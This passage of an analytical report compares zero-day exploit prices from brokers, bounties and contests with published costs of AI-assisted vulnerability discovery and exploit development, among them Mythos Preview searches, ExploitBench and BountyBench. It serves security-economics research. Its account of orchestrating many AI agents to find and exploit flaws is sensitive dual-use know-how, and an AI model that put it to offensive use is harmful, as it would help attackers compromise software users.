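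This explanation fits the theory, but the prices are weak evidence for it. Goodin (2019) wrote in Ars Technica that Zerodium's previous list had no Android price because the company had paid case by case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new $2.5 million Android offer was higher than what Zerodium had been paying. The top iPhone offer stayed at $2 million despite the glut.

The high Android price may also reflect publicity. PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* noted that the list appeared days after Google researchers revealed a mass hack of iPhones, when journalists were already writing about phone security. Another possible explanation is fragmentation. Bekrar said Android was difficult partly because many versions are in use at once. A chain that works on most Android phones has to work across more variety than one for iPhones, so it may cost more even if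 no single Android phone is harder to hack.

A less famous change on the same list is a better test. iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones* reported that Zerodium, which had offered $1 million each for one-click and zero-click iMessage exploits, cut the one-click offer to $500,000 and raised the zero-click offer to $1.5 million. Both exploits attack the same app, so a general change in demand for iPhone access should have moved the two prices in the same direction, but the price fell for the easier exploit and rose for the harder one. However, buyers may also have come to prefer zero-click attacks, or Zerodium may have just split one price into two.

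The glut continued in May 2020, when Zerodium began a two-to-three-month pause in buying iPhone exploits that take over Safari, escape a sandbox or gain higher privileges on the phone. Bekrar told SecurityWeek (*Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus*) that demand had always been very high, but technical challenges had kept supply low. Then iPhone submissions jumped, while Android submissions stayed level. Zerodium first cut its iPhone prices and, when that was not enough, stopped buying.

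Bekrar thought the likely causes were a growing number of iPhone researchers and public jailbreaks, which made it easier to study the phone's inner workings. *Software 'bug broker' Zerodium to stop buying iOS exploits due to oversupply* added that researchers had more time during the pandemic lockdowns and that iOS 13 was unusually buggy. Jailbreaks and buggy software reduce the work needed for each exploit, but extra researchers and time increase supply even if each exploit takes as much work as before. All four would lower prices, so the price drop does not show how much easier iPhones had become to hack.

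Bekrar was also a buyer, and buyers benefit when sellers believe there is a glut. The pause is more convincing evidence of a glut than his comments, because a broker loses sales when it turns away exploits that its customers want.

While the pause was in effect, Zerodium's website still offered up to $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, so an analyst who followed only the top price would have missed the change. That chain had to survive a restart, and Bekrar said the difficulty of doing this was one of the few things still protecting iPhones.

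### Did hardening raise prices?

Brokers have long attributed high offers to technical difficulty. When Zerodium announced its million-dollar bounty in 2015, it said iOS had the "highest cost and complexity of vulnerability exploitation", according to Fortune (2015). Crowdfense raised its offer for an iPhone chain from $3 million to between $5 million and $7 million in 2024, which 9to5Mac, summarising a TechCrunch report, attributed to Apple and Google improving their security and patching flaws more quickly. Dowd, speaking from the seller's side, also described rising costs and shorter lifespans.

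Hardening should raise the price of an exploit chain, but faster patching should lower what a buyer will pay for it. Suppose an iPhone chain lasted 18 months in 2019 and nine months in 2024. A buyer who paid $3 million in 2019 would have spent about $167,000 per month of access, and one who paid $7 million in 2024 would have spent about $778,000, or 4.7 times as much. If customers pay such prices, the monthly cost of access has risen much faster than the price of a chain.

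Crowdfense's stated budget doubled between 2019 and 2024, so it may also have raised its offers because its customers had more money. Or it may have been competing with Operation Zero's $20 million offer. 9to5Mac noted that Russian prices might be inflated because the war in Ukraine and sanctions discourage people from dealing with a Russian company. In that case, part of the Russian price compensates sellers for legal risk rather than for the difficulty of hacking phones.

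In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which combines hardware and software in the iPhone 17 to make memory errors like the one in the invented photo reader harder to exploit. CyberScoop reported Apple's prediction that it would make exploit chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". Apple based this prediction on its own tests against spyware attacks from the previous three years and gave no figure for the added cost.

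Crowdfense's iPhone offer was still $5 million to $7 million when Trend Micro checked its list in April 2026. Most iPhones in use did not have the new protection, so a chain for older models would still have been valuable. Crowdfense may also update its list rarely, as five years passed between its 2019 and 2024 prices. Separate prices for the iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 would be a much better test, because the two phones hold similar information but only the newer one has the protection.

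### Why are firewall exploits cheap?

Firewalls, which filter traffic, and VPN gateways, which let staff connect from outside, are often called edge devices because they stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet edge device. This is a small fraction of what it offers for phone exploits, although an edge device exploit can be very useful.

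Trend Micro concludes that exploits for edge devices, such as VPN gateways, are underpriced for the access they give. Its example is Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN gateway with around 33,000 installations, mostly in companies and governments. The gateway connects directly to the organisation's directory of users and passwords. In one intrusion, attackers stole the gateway's own password for that directory and used it to gain administrator rights over the wider network. Spies have used a single edge-device exploit against hundreds of victims.

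Usefulness alone doesn't explain why an exploit that opens hundreds of corporate networks costs a seventieth as much as one that opens phones. The likely reason is that many people can find flaws in edge devices. Competition between sellers then keeps the price close to the cost of the work, so it measures difficulty better than the price of a phone exploit chain that only a few teams can build.

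How long flaws last is also evidence against usefulness as the main explanation for prices. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated how long attackers could have used 233 flaws before a patch. They counted from the last major software release before each flaw's discovery, since they rarely knew when the flaw first appeared. Flaws in home routers and similar equipment lasted 1,078 days on average, and those in business systems such as mail servers lasted 1,115 days. These averages exclude firewalls, which the researchers categorized separately. Phones received minor updates every 20 days on average. An exploit that works for three years should be worth more to a buyer than one that an update may soon break, yet Crowdfense offers only $50,000 for a home router exploit.

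Part of the price gap arises because hacking a firewall may take only one exploit, while hacking a phone takes a chain of them. But Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a single-step exploit that gains higher privileges on Windows. Even four steps at that price would cost only $400,000, less than a tenth of its lowest iPhone offer.

Attackers also have cheaper alternatives to buying a zero-day, such as exploiting n-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. Ivanti patched one serious flaw in February 2025, and about a month later a group of spies began exploiting it on gateways whose owners had not updated. If n-days work this well, few buyers will pay much for a zero-day.

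Firewall exploits may also be cheap because edge devices are less useful to the brokers' customers than to spies in general. Police investigating a suspect want the suspect's messages, and an exploit for a company's firewall is little help in getting them. Chinese state groups are among the heaviest users of edge-device exploits, but China has its own state-directed market, so their demand may never reach Crowdfense. Low firewall prices are therefore good evidence that access to many networks does not guarantee a high price, but they do not prove that firewalls are 70 times easier to hack than iPhones.

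### How much work did 200 exploits take?

A direct test would compare prices with records of the work involved. The closest thing to such records is in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND. A private group of exploit developers, which the study calls BUSBY, supplied data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. For 159 of these, the data included the dates when a developer found the flaw and when the exploit fully worked.

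The median time between those dates was 22 days. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and 10 percent took more than 90 days. The slowest took 955 days because of reliability problems. The data did not cover the search for the flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals experienced in exploit development how long that search takes. Their answers suggested an average of about a month.

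They then estimated the cost of labour. A developer earning $150,000 a year costs an employer about 40 percent more than that, or $210,000. Dividing by 261 working days gives $805 a day. The search and the development together take about 37 working days, so the labour costs

$805 × 37.2 = about $29,900.

Ablon and Bogart reported, based on their interviews, that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000. They concluded that value and scarcity account for most of an exploit's price, and labour for the smaller part.

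That conclusion depends on the cost of failed attempts, which their estimate leaves out. If only three attempts in ten succeeded, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the labour for each working exploit would cost about $100,000, which is the whole price at the top of the usual range. If six in ten succeeded, it would cost about $50,000, the bottom of the range. BUSBY's records contain only exploits that worked, so nobody can calculate its success rate from them.

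Using the median also understates the average exploit's cost. Judging by the study's chart of development times, the mean was about 45 days or more, because a few exploits took very long. Using 45 days instead of 22 brings the labour cost to about $43,000, before counting failures. This estimate may be too high, since developers sometimes put a difficult exploit aside for months.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that hardening always makes exploits harder to build. Before 2007, BUSBY's developers mostly attacked the stack, a simple and orderly part of a program's memory. Software makers added protections there, so the developers moved to the heap, which is more complicated but was less protected at the time. Exploits took as long to develop as before. A defence can make one kind of attack much harder without making it harder to break in overall, as long as attackers can find another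 route. Apple's newer protections cover memory more broadly, so attackers may not be able to switch to a less protected part in the same way.

Development time also did not differ clearly between the study's main platforms, which were Windows, Linux and other computer systems. The study had no separate category for phones, so it cannot show whether phone chains, the most expensive products, take more work than other exploits. The result is therefore only limited evidence against using prices to measure difficulty.

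The BUSBY group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody else made the flaw public, though a quarter lasted 1.5 years or less. Five that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sample is small, but the difference could mean that developers keep their best exploits and sell the weaker ones. Market prices would then understate the cost of a long-lasting exploit.

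The interviews also cast doubt on published prices. One firm said it charged three to five times what Zerodium's list offered. Others said developers and brokers commonly try to influence the market by exaggerating their prices to anyone who might publish them.

Maintaining a government's whole supply of cyber weapons costs far more than the labour for one exploit. Tierney and colleagues estimated that the US Marine Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if it keeps exactly five. A weapon includes more than an exploit, and the model's inputs are very uncertain, but the estimate gives an idea of why a government might find a multimillion-dollar price for a phone exploit chain reasonable.

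### Prices on a criminal forum

Criminal markets are easier to observe, although they sell different goods. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible identity to gain access to a Russian-language forum. He collected data on 89 exploits, sold or rented in 38 packages between 2010 and 2017. All were n-day exploits, targeting 57 known flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. Prices for single exploits ranged from about $150 to $8,000.

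Exploits became cheaper with age, but at very different rates. In Allodi's fullest model, an exploit for Oracle's Java that was twice as old as another cost about 60 percent less, while exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software kept nearly all their value. Age gives owners time to patch their computers and other criminals time to copy the code, but it doesn't change the work that went into a finished exploit. Java exploits had also become less useful after 2013, when web browsers began blocking Java by default. Prices therefore seem to have fallen because the exploits became less useful and less scarce, though the model's sample included only five Java exploits.

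Allodi found no link between an exploit's price and the flaw's score on a standard severity scale. This is weak evidence against the difficulty theory, because the score mostly measures how much harm a flaw can do. The scale includes a rating for how complicated an attack is, but 55 of the 57 flaws were rated low or medium, so there was little variation in difficulty for the prices to reflect.

Prices do seem to affect which exploits attackers use. Allodi compared exploits sold on the forum with the security company Symantec's records of exploits used in mass attacks. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 appeared in those records. Doubling a package's price was associated with roughly half the odds of its exploits appearing, after allowing for severity and the amount of discussion on the forum. High prices may discourage use. Buyers of expensive packages may also choose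 their targets more carefully, which would make their attacks harder for Symantec to notice.

Prices can differ twentyfold between markets without any difference in how hard the software is to hack. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) found a median price of $100 for hacking tools on English-language forums, mainly Hackforums, against $2,000 in Allodi's data from a Russian forum. The Russian forum screened its members and sold more finished products, while some of the cheap offers on Hackforums were subscriptions or repackaged versions of old exploits.

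### Bounties and contests

Software makers' bounties have clearer rules than brokers' offers, and the public sometimes learns whether anyone collected the money. In October 2025 Apple announced higher rewards for several kinds of attack:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million | 2 times |
| One-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million | 4 times |
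| Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million | 4 times |
| Access to a locked phone in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 times |
| Escape from an app's sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 | 3.3 times |

Apple gave two main reasons for changing its rewards. Its new defences had made exploits harder and slower to develop, so it wanted to keep encouraging advanced research. It also wanted to pay most for attacks like those spyware vendors use, and it reduced rewards for kinds that rarely occur in practice. The first reason is about difficulty and the second is about usefulness, and Apple did not say how much each contributed. Apple quadrupled its wireless reward even though it had never seen a real zero-click attack that relied only on being nearby, so real-world use cannot explain every increase.

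The Stack saw another motive, persuading researchers to sell to Apple instead of brokers. If so, Apple was partly responding to competitors' prices, and its increase is not independent evidence that iPhones had become harder to hack.

The rewards Apple has paid are more informative than the maximum rewards it offers. Since 2020 it has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each, and several reports have earned $500,000. Each of those $500,000 payments is evidence that somebody was willing to deliver a particular attack for that amount, which a broker's price list cannot provide.

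Unclaimed rewards can also indicate difficulty. Apple's programme has covered Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that blocks malicious software, since 2020, and nobody has reported a complete bypass that needs no action from the user. Apple now offers $100,000 for one. It also offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service, but nobody has demonstrated such access either. Unlike Zerodium in 2020, Apple has no reason to turn away valid reports, so years without a claim suggest that these attacks are difficult, or at least that the old rewards were too low to attract anyone able to carry them out.

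An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of difficulty when brokers pay much more. In 2019, Google's bounties went up to $200,000 for critical flaws while Zerodium was offering $2.5 million for an Android exploit chain, so a researcher with a working chain had a strong reason not to report it to Google. Apple's $2 million bounty is closer to the brokers' prices, but still well below Crowdfense's offer of at least $5 million. If nobody claims Apple's bounty, researchers with working chains may have sold them elsewhere.

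Results are easier to see in contests such as Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, where researchers attack fully patched devices for cash prizes. In Ireland in 2024, an attack that combined nine flaws to get through a small-office router and into a storage device earned $100,000. Crowdfense offers as much for a single Cisco exploit, which suggests that flaws in small-office equipment are easy to find. However, contestants also win publicity, so some may accept less than their work cost.

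Comparing prizes from the 2023 and 2024 contests with Crowdfense's offers shows that brokers pay a much larger premium for some targets than for others:

| Target | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense offer | Offer divided by prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, full chain | $250,000 | $5 million to $7 million | 20 to 28 |
| Browser, full chain (Chrome for the offer) | $85,000 to $200,000 | $1.5 million | 7.5 to 18 |
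| Escape from a VMware virtual machine | $150,000 to $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 to 3.3 |
| Higher privileges on Windows | $30,000 to $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 to 3.3 |
| Home router | $3,000 to $25,000 | $50,000 | 2 to 17 |

Trend Micro puts the premium for home and small-office devices at two to five times and takes it as further evidence that edge-device exploits are underpriced. However, its own figures show a premium of up to 17 times for a router, and the contests did not include corporate firewalls. The table also supports a different conclusion, that phone exploits are expensive partly because governments want them so much. The phone prize is ten times the highest router prize, but Crowdfense's phone offers are 100 to 140 times its router offer. If the prizes roughly reflect effort, difficulty explains only part of the gap between Crowdfense's phone and router offers.

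However, the organiser sets those prizes in advance, and a contest exploit has to work only briefly on a known device. A government's phone chain needs extra engineering, which is also part of the difficulty, so the prizes probably understate how much more work a phone chain takes.

Apple has since found a way to make the product more uniform. It builds markers called Target Flags into its operating system, and researchers capture them to prove how much control an exploit gives, from altering a single value in the processor to running their own code. The captured flag helps determine the reward, which Apple pays once it has checked the result, without waiting for a patch. If Apple published how often researchers captured each flag and what it paid them, outsiders could compare the price of the same level of control across iPhone models.

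## What does it cost to find and build an exploit with AI?

Researchers who test AI models on hacking tasks sometimes publish what the tests cost, which exploit developers almost never do. Their figures are the most direct public evidence of production cost, but most cover only the model bill, the AI company's charge for running the model. The bill depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI security agents, found that only 32 percent of the papers it covers report cost or token use, and 2 percent report economic or bounty value.

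### Searching for flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how they used it to search for zero-days. Their software started many copies of the model, gave each one a different file from a program, and asked it to find a security flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

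Their best-known search covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a computer remotely. The run that found it cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warned that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

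The cost of finding the flaw depends on the value of the several dozen other findings from the same search. If they had no value, the flaw cost up to $20,000. Pesoli and colleagues took "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, so dividing the cost evenly gives at most $417 to $833 per finding. Neither calculation includes the time people spent checking the reports.

A search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that another company, Depthfirst, had found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg and claimed to have done comparable work at a tenth of the cost. That would be about $1,000 in total, or $48 per flaw. But the flaws may not have been equally serious, and the two companies may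 have counted costs differently.

The security company Xint avoided part of this problem by testing different models on the same flaw. For Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, it gave seven generally available models the task of finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best early model ran for 25 hours and spent $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. (Xint dates the failure both to May and to eight months before the latest result.)

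The tenfold drop between July and September is good evidence that this flaw became cheaper to find. The $350 attempt failed, which suggests that finding the flaw would have cost that model more than $350. Nobody knows how much more, so nobody can calculate how far the cost fell from the first test to the last. Xint also sells AI security testing, and other flaws may not have become cheaper to find as quickly.

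Finding a flaw that testers already know about is also easier to budget for than a real search. An attacker searching a new program does not know whether it contains a critical flaw, and has to pay for searches that find nothing. Pesoli and colleagues argue that tests on known flaws are useful for checking whether a system still works, but do not measure the cost of discovery.

The software around the model can affect the cost as much as the model does. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four AI agents the same ten programs and asked them to find a flaw and trigger a crash. They included failed attempts in the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an agent called OpenCode succeeded on all ten programs for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. Another agent, Cybench, used the same model but succeeded on only five, for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Lu and Chen ran each combination only once,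 so some of this elevenfold difference may be luck, but it is large enough to show that quoting a cost for a model alone can be misleading.

Costs vary even more with the target. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports model costs of five to eight cents per valid exploit for small web software packages. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that cost $1,461.25 to search eight larger projects, including $442.66 for the encryption library OpenSSL. The system reduced the cost by first discarding code that an attacker could not reach. Analysing all the code would have cost about $23,700.

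### Building exploits from known flaws

Most published costs for building an exploit are for n-days. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of the computer. More than half the attempts succeeded. One exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day, while another, which combined two flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

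These are the costs of two successes that Carlini and colleagues chose as good demonstrations. They did not publish the total cost of all 40 attempts. Both exploits need a permission that most well-protected computers do not give ordinary users.

Mythos Preview also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the same team's several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit. If each scan cost $20, the upper limit of the OpenBSD average, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000. A list of costs per successful exploit would omit this spending.

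Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave 21 recent Windows security patches to Mythos Preview. The model triggered crashes with 18 of the patched flaws for about $2,200, or $122 each. For eight of the flaws, it built exploits that gave full control of the computer, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. An exploit cost about 16 times as much as a crash. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection would add to the cost.

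The most complete accounts of failed attempts come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, with three attempts per flaw. Its software checks for 16 levels of control, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, much as Apple's Target Flags do for iPhones. The table below multiplies the average cost per attempt by all 123 attempts.

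| Model and setup | Average cost per attempt | Flaws fully exploited | Cost of all attempts | Cost per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $203.93 | 18 | $25,083 | $1,394 |
| Mythos Preview, with reminders during the task | $298.59 | 16 | $36,727 | $2,295 |
| GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | 0 | $6,322 | – |
| GPT-5.5, with reminders during the task | $66.86 | 0 | $8,224 | – |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own coding tool | About $10 | 1 | About $1,230 | About $1,230 |

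On one flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. Its cost per exploited flaw across the whole benchmark was 32 times as high, so the cost of the easiest target is a poor guide to the cost of the others.

The last row of the table shows a slightly lower cost than the first, but GPT-5.5 exploited only that same flaw. Dividing each model's total cost by its number of successes compares models on different sets of targets. A model that can exploit only easy flaws may look cheap because it never completes an expensive exploit.

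The security company Hacktron published one of the few accounts that include human time, *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit*. An experienced researcher used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, to build an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The model bill was $2,283. The model tried 27 approaches that failed, and the researcher spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. The researcher valued this time at about $4,000, which brings the total to roughly $6,300, nearly three times the model bill. Attacking Discord's users with the exploit would still have required another flaw.

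An experiment on Firefox suggests that the model cost of a fixed task can fall quickly. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits, at about $2,000 each. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. They did not publish the cost, but even at ten times the earlier total, each exploit would have cost about $220. In both experiments Firefox ran without some of its usual protections, so neither figure is the cost of breaking into a real user's browser.

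### From the model bill to a usable result

Pesoli and colleagues developed formulas for the costs that a model bill leaves out. They divide a search into five kinds of work. In a simplified version of their notation,

total cost = G + V + I + R + T.

| Symbol | Work | How to calculate the cost |
|---|---|---|
| G | Generating reports of possible flaws | Runs × model cost per run, plus the cost of tools |
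| V | Checking the reports and removing duplicates | N × hours per report × hourly cost |
| I | Establishing what an attacker could do with a genuine flaw | N × s × hours per flaw × hourly cost |
| R | Preparing a fix, with tests and an explanation | N × s × hours per flaw × hourly cost |
| T | Reviewing, prioritising and releasing the fix | N × s × hours per flaw × hourly cost |

N is the number of reports, and s is the share that describe genuine security flaws. Hours and hourly costs can differ for each kind of work. The model cost of a run is

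(input tokens × price per input token) + (output tokens × price per output token).

At the paper's prices, Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a run with three million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $15 + $5 = $20.

The cost of a usable result depends on what the buyer needs. If e is the share of genuine flaws that an attacker could exploit, then

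cost per genuine flaw = (G + V) / (N × s)

cost per exploitable flaw = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s).

Pesoli and colleagues designed these formulas for people who fix software. An exploit developer would leave out R and T but would have to pay to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, combine it with other exploits and maintain it.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs at $20 each, which produce 200 reports. An expert who costs $200 an hour spends two hours on each report and finds that 20 percent of the reports describe genuine flaws. Experts then spend 20 hours on each genuine flaw and conclude that an attacker could exploit 10 percent of them.

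| Work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 1,000 × $20 | $20,000 |
| Checking reports | 200 × 2 hours × $200 | $80,000 |
| Testing what an attacker could do | 40 × 20 hours × $200 | $160,000 |
| Total | | $260,000 |

The search leaves the company with 40 genuine flaws, four of them exploitable. A genuine flaw costs $2,500 to find and check, and an exploitable one costs

$260,000 / 4 = $65,000.

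The model bill is 8 percent of the total. If the company published only the cost of the run that found one of the four flaws, it would report $20, which is 3,250 times too low. The company still does not have an exploit it could sell.

The 20 percent figure is close to one from a real search. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports written with Claude Opus 4.6, and Pesoli and colleagues count 22 of these, or 19.6 percent, as accepted vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 described real bugs, so the other 90 were apparently defects that did not count as security vulnerabilities, and someone still had to separate them from the 22 that did.

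AI can also do much of the checking. For memory errors like the one in the invented photo reader, standard testing tools can confirm a crash automatically. Suppose these tools reject the 160 other reports at negligible cost, and experts spend two hours on each of the 40 genuine flaws, for $16,000. The model then makes three attempts to exploit each flaw, at the ExploitBench average of $204 per attempt, for about $24,500. The total falls to about $60,500, or $15,000 per exploitable flaw, even though the model bill more than doubles.

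Flaws in a program's logic are harder to check automatically, because the program may appear to work normally while giving someone access they should not have. Anthropic also still hired security contractors to check reports of its most serious findings before sending them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. This suggests checking could eventually become cheaper, but Anthropic did not publish what the contractors cost.

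### A $50 run and a $7 million offer

The marginal cost of finding a flaw with AI is the cost of all the additional runs needed to find it, including those that fail. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, a famously secure operating system, in a run that cost under $50. The Internet Governance Project used that run to argue that the marginal cost of discovering a critical vulnerability had dropped to tens of dollars, but the $50 covers only the run that succeeded. Partly for the same reason, dividing Crowdfense's top offer of $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain by $50 does not show that AI has made hacking 140,000 times cheaper.

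Counting the whole OpenBSD search raises the cost to $20,000 and reduces the ratio to 350. But the two figures would still be for very different products, a flaw and a full chain, which are two of the four goods that Ellis distinguishes.

| | OpenBSD run | Crowdfense's iPhone offer |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A flaw that crashes a computer | Control of a phone without any action by the victim |
| Amount of work | One flaw, with code to demonstrate it | Usually several exploits that work together |
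| Reliability | Enough to demonstrate the flaw | Enough for a government operation |
| Who may know | The maker, so that it can fix the flaw | Only the buyer and seller |
| Meaning of the dollar figure | The model bill for one successful run | The most a broker publicly says it will pay |

The $7 million also isn't what the iPhone chain cost to build without AI, so comparing it with even an accurate cost of building the same chain with AI would not show how much AI had reduced the cost.

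AI can also help build more valuable, complex exploits. Carlini and colleagues worked with Mythos Preview to build a web page that used three exploits to give an attacker deep access to a visitor's operating system. The first exploited the browser, the second escaped the browser's sandbox and the third gained higher privileges. This chain is much closer to what brokers buy, but Anthropic did not publish what it cost to build.

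AI costs and broker prices are more comparable for Windows, where both are for exploits that do roughly the same job. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that gains higher privileges on Windows, about 50 times the $2,000 that Xiao and colleagues spent per exploit. However, the $2,000 doesn't include the cost of finding the flaw, because Xiao and colleagues gave the model the patch for each one, while a broker wants an unknown flaw that no patch reveals.

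The best match is Google's v8CTF programme, which pays $10,000 for a working V8 exploit and accepts known flaws. Lee and Brumley based their benchmark on the same kind of exploit, and Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 per exploited flaw. The reward is therefore about seven times the model cost, rather than 140,000 times. But Google pays only the first person to submit an exploit that works on the current version, and the $10,000 reward doesn't measure how much human work the exploit takes.

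### What does a score in dollars mean?

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored AI agents by the bounties that software makers had paid people for the same work. It rebuilt 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws, whose bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw provided three tasks. In the first, an agent had to find a flaw in the system and demonstrate it without being told where to look. In the second, it had to write an exploit from a description of the known flaw, and in the third, it had to write a patch from a description. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

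The table shows four of the eight agents. Only the tasks of finding and fixing flaws have dollar scores, because bounty programmes do not pay separately for the exploit task. Each cost appears to be the total for all tasks of that type.

| Agent | Flaws found | Bounties for finding | Model bill for finding | Flaws exploited | Flaws fixed | Bounties for fixing | Model bill for fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
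| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | $123 | 47.5% | 90% | $14,152 | $45 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | $2,400 | $70 | 32.5% | 90% | $14,422 | $21 |
| Claude Code | 5% | $1,350 | $185 | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 | $82 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5% | $1,025 | $203 | 67.5% | 60% | $11,285 | $66 |

Finding flaws was much harder for the agents than exploiting or fixing them. The best agent at finding flaws succeeded on five of the 40 tasks, while two agents each fixed 36. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline for measuring progress.

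Three agents in the table succeeded on two tasks each, but their dollar scores ranged from $1,025 to $2,400 because they earned different bounties. Makers usually pay more for flaws that could do more damage, and a serious flaw may be easy to find. A higher dollar score therefore means that an agent did work that makers valued more, but not necessarily harder work.

The scores don't measure profit either. The flaws the o3-high agent found carried bounties worth 30 times its model bill, but makers had already paid those bounties to other people. A bounty hunter would have to find flaws nobody had reported, write reports and answer the maker's questions, sometimes for months.

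The eight agents together found flaws worth $9,700 in bounties, counting each bounty once for every agent that found the flaw. The total rose to $18,705 when Zhang and colleagues told the agents which standard category of flaw to look for. An attacker without that hint could try every category in turn, but there are nearly 1,000, so the bill for running the models could grow much faster than the bounties.

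Other benchmarks use dollars to measure how much an exploit can steal rather than what it costs to build. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models tried to steal cryptocurrency from simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. That figure depends on how much money the contracts held, so the same exploit would score ten times as high against a contract holding ten times as much, without being any harder to build.

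### A like-for-like comparison

Measuring AI uplift requires building the same exploit with and without AI, to the same specification and against the same version of the software with the same protections switched on. The comparison must include everyone's failed attempts and the hours people spend directing the model and checking its results.

Each published test meets some of these conditions. Xint kept the flaw the same, Lee and Brumley used a fixed specification and averaged the cost over all attempts, and Hacktron recorded human time. But none measured what the same work cost a team without AI.

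Researchers sometimes fill this gap with an assumption. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports an AI cost of $112.40 for testing a deliberately vulnerable company network. It compares this with $1,200 to $2,400 for a junior human tester, assuming 8 to 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. The paper calls the comparison illustrative, and nobody timed a human tester on that network. RAND's estimate of about $29,900 in labour per exploit has a firmer basis, but it covers different targets from 2002 to 2016.

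A better experiment would choose ten targets and assign comparable expert teams at random to work with or without AI, under the same deadline. Suppose the teams without AI spend $600,000 on wages and deliver three exploits that meet the specification. The teams with AI spend $300,000 on wages and $60,000 on models, and deliver six. The production costs are

without AI: $600,000 / 3 = $200,000

with AI: $360,000 / 6 = $60,000.

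AI has reduced the average cost by 70 percent. Comparing the $200,000 with a $2,000 model bill for one successful exploit would instead give a reduction of 99 percent.

The experimenters should also compare costs on each target that both groups solved, because the averages may cover targets of different difficulty. If the teams without AI solved only the three easiest targets, their $200,000 average is for easier exploits than the other teams' $60,000, and the 70 percent reduction understates the effect of AI. For targets that only one group solved, the experimenters can report that the other group's cost would have been higher than what it spent before giving up.

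A third group, with AI but no security training, would show how much expertise AI replaces. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without such training have asked Mythos Preview to find a remote exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. If novices with AI could build the same exploits as experts, more people could enter the trade, even if AI saved the experts little money.

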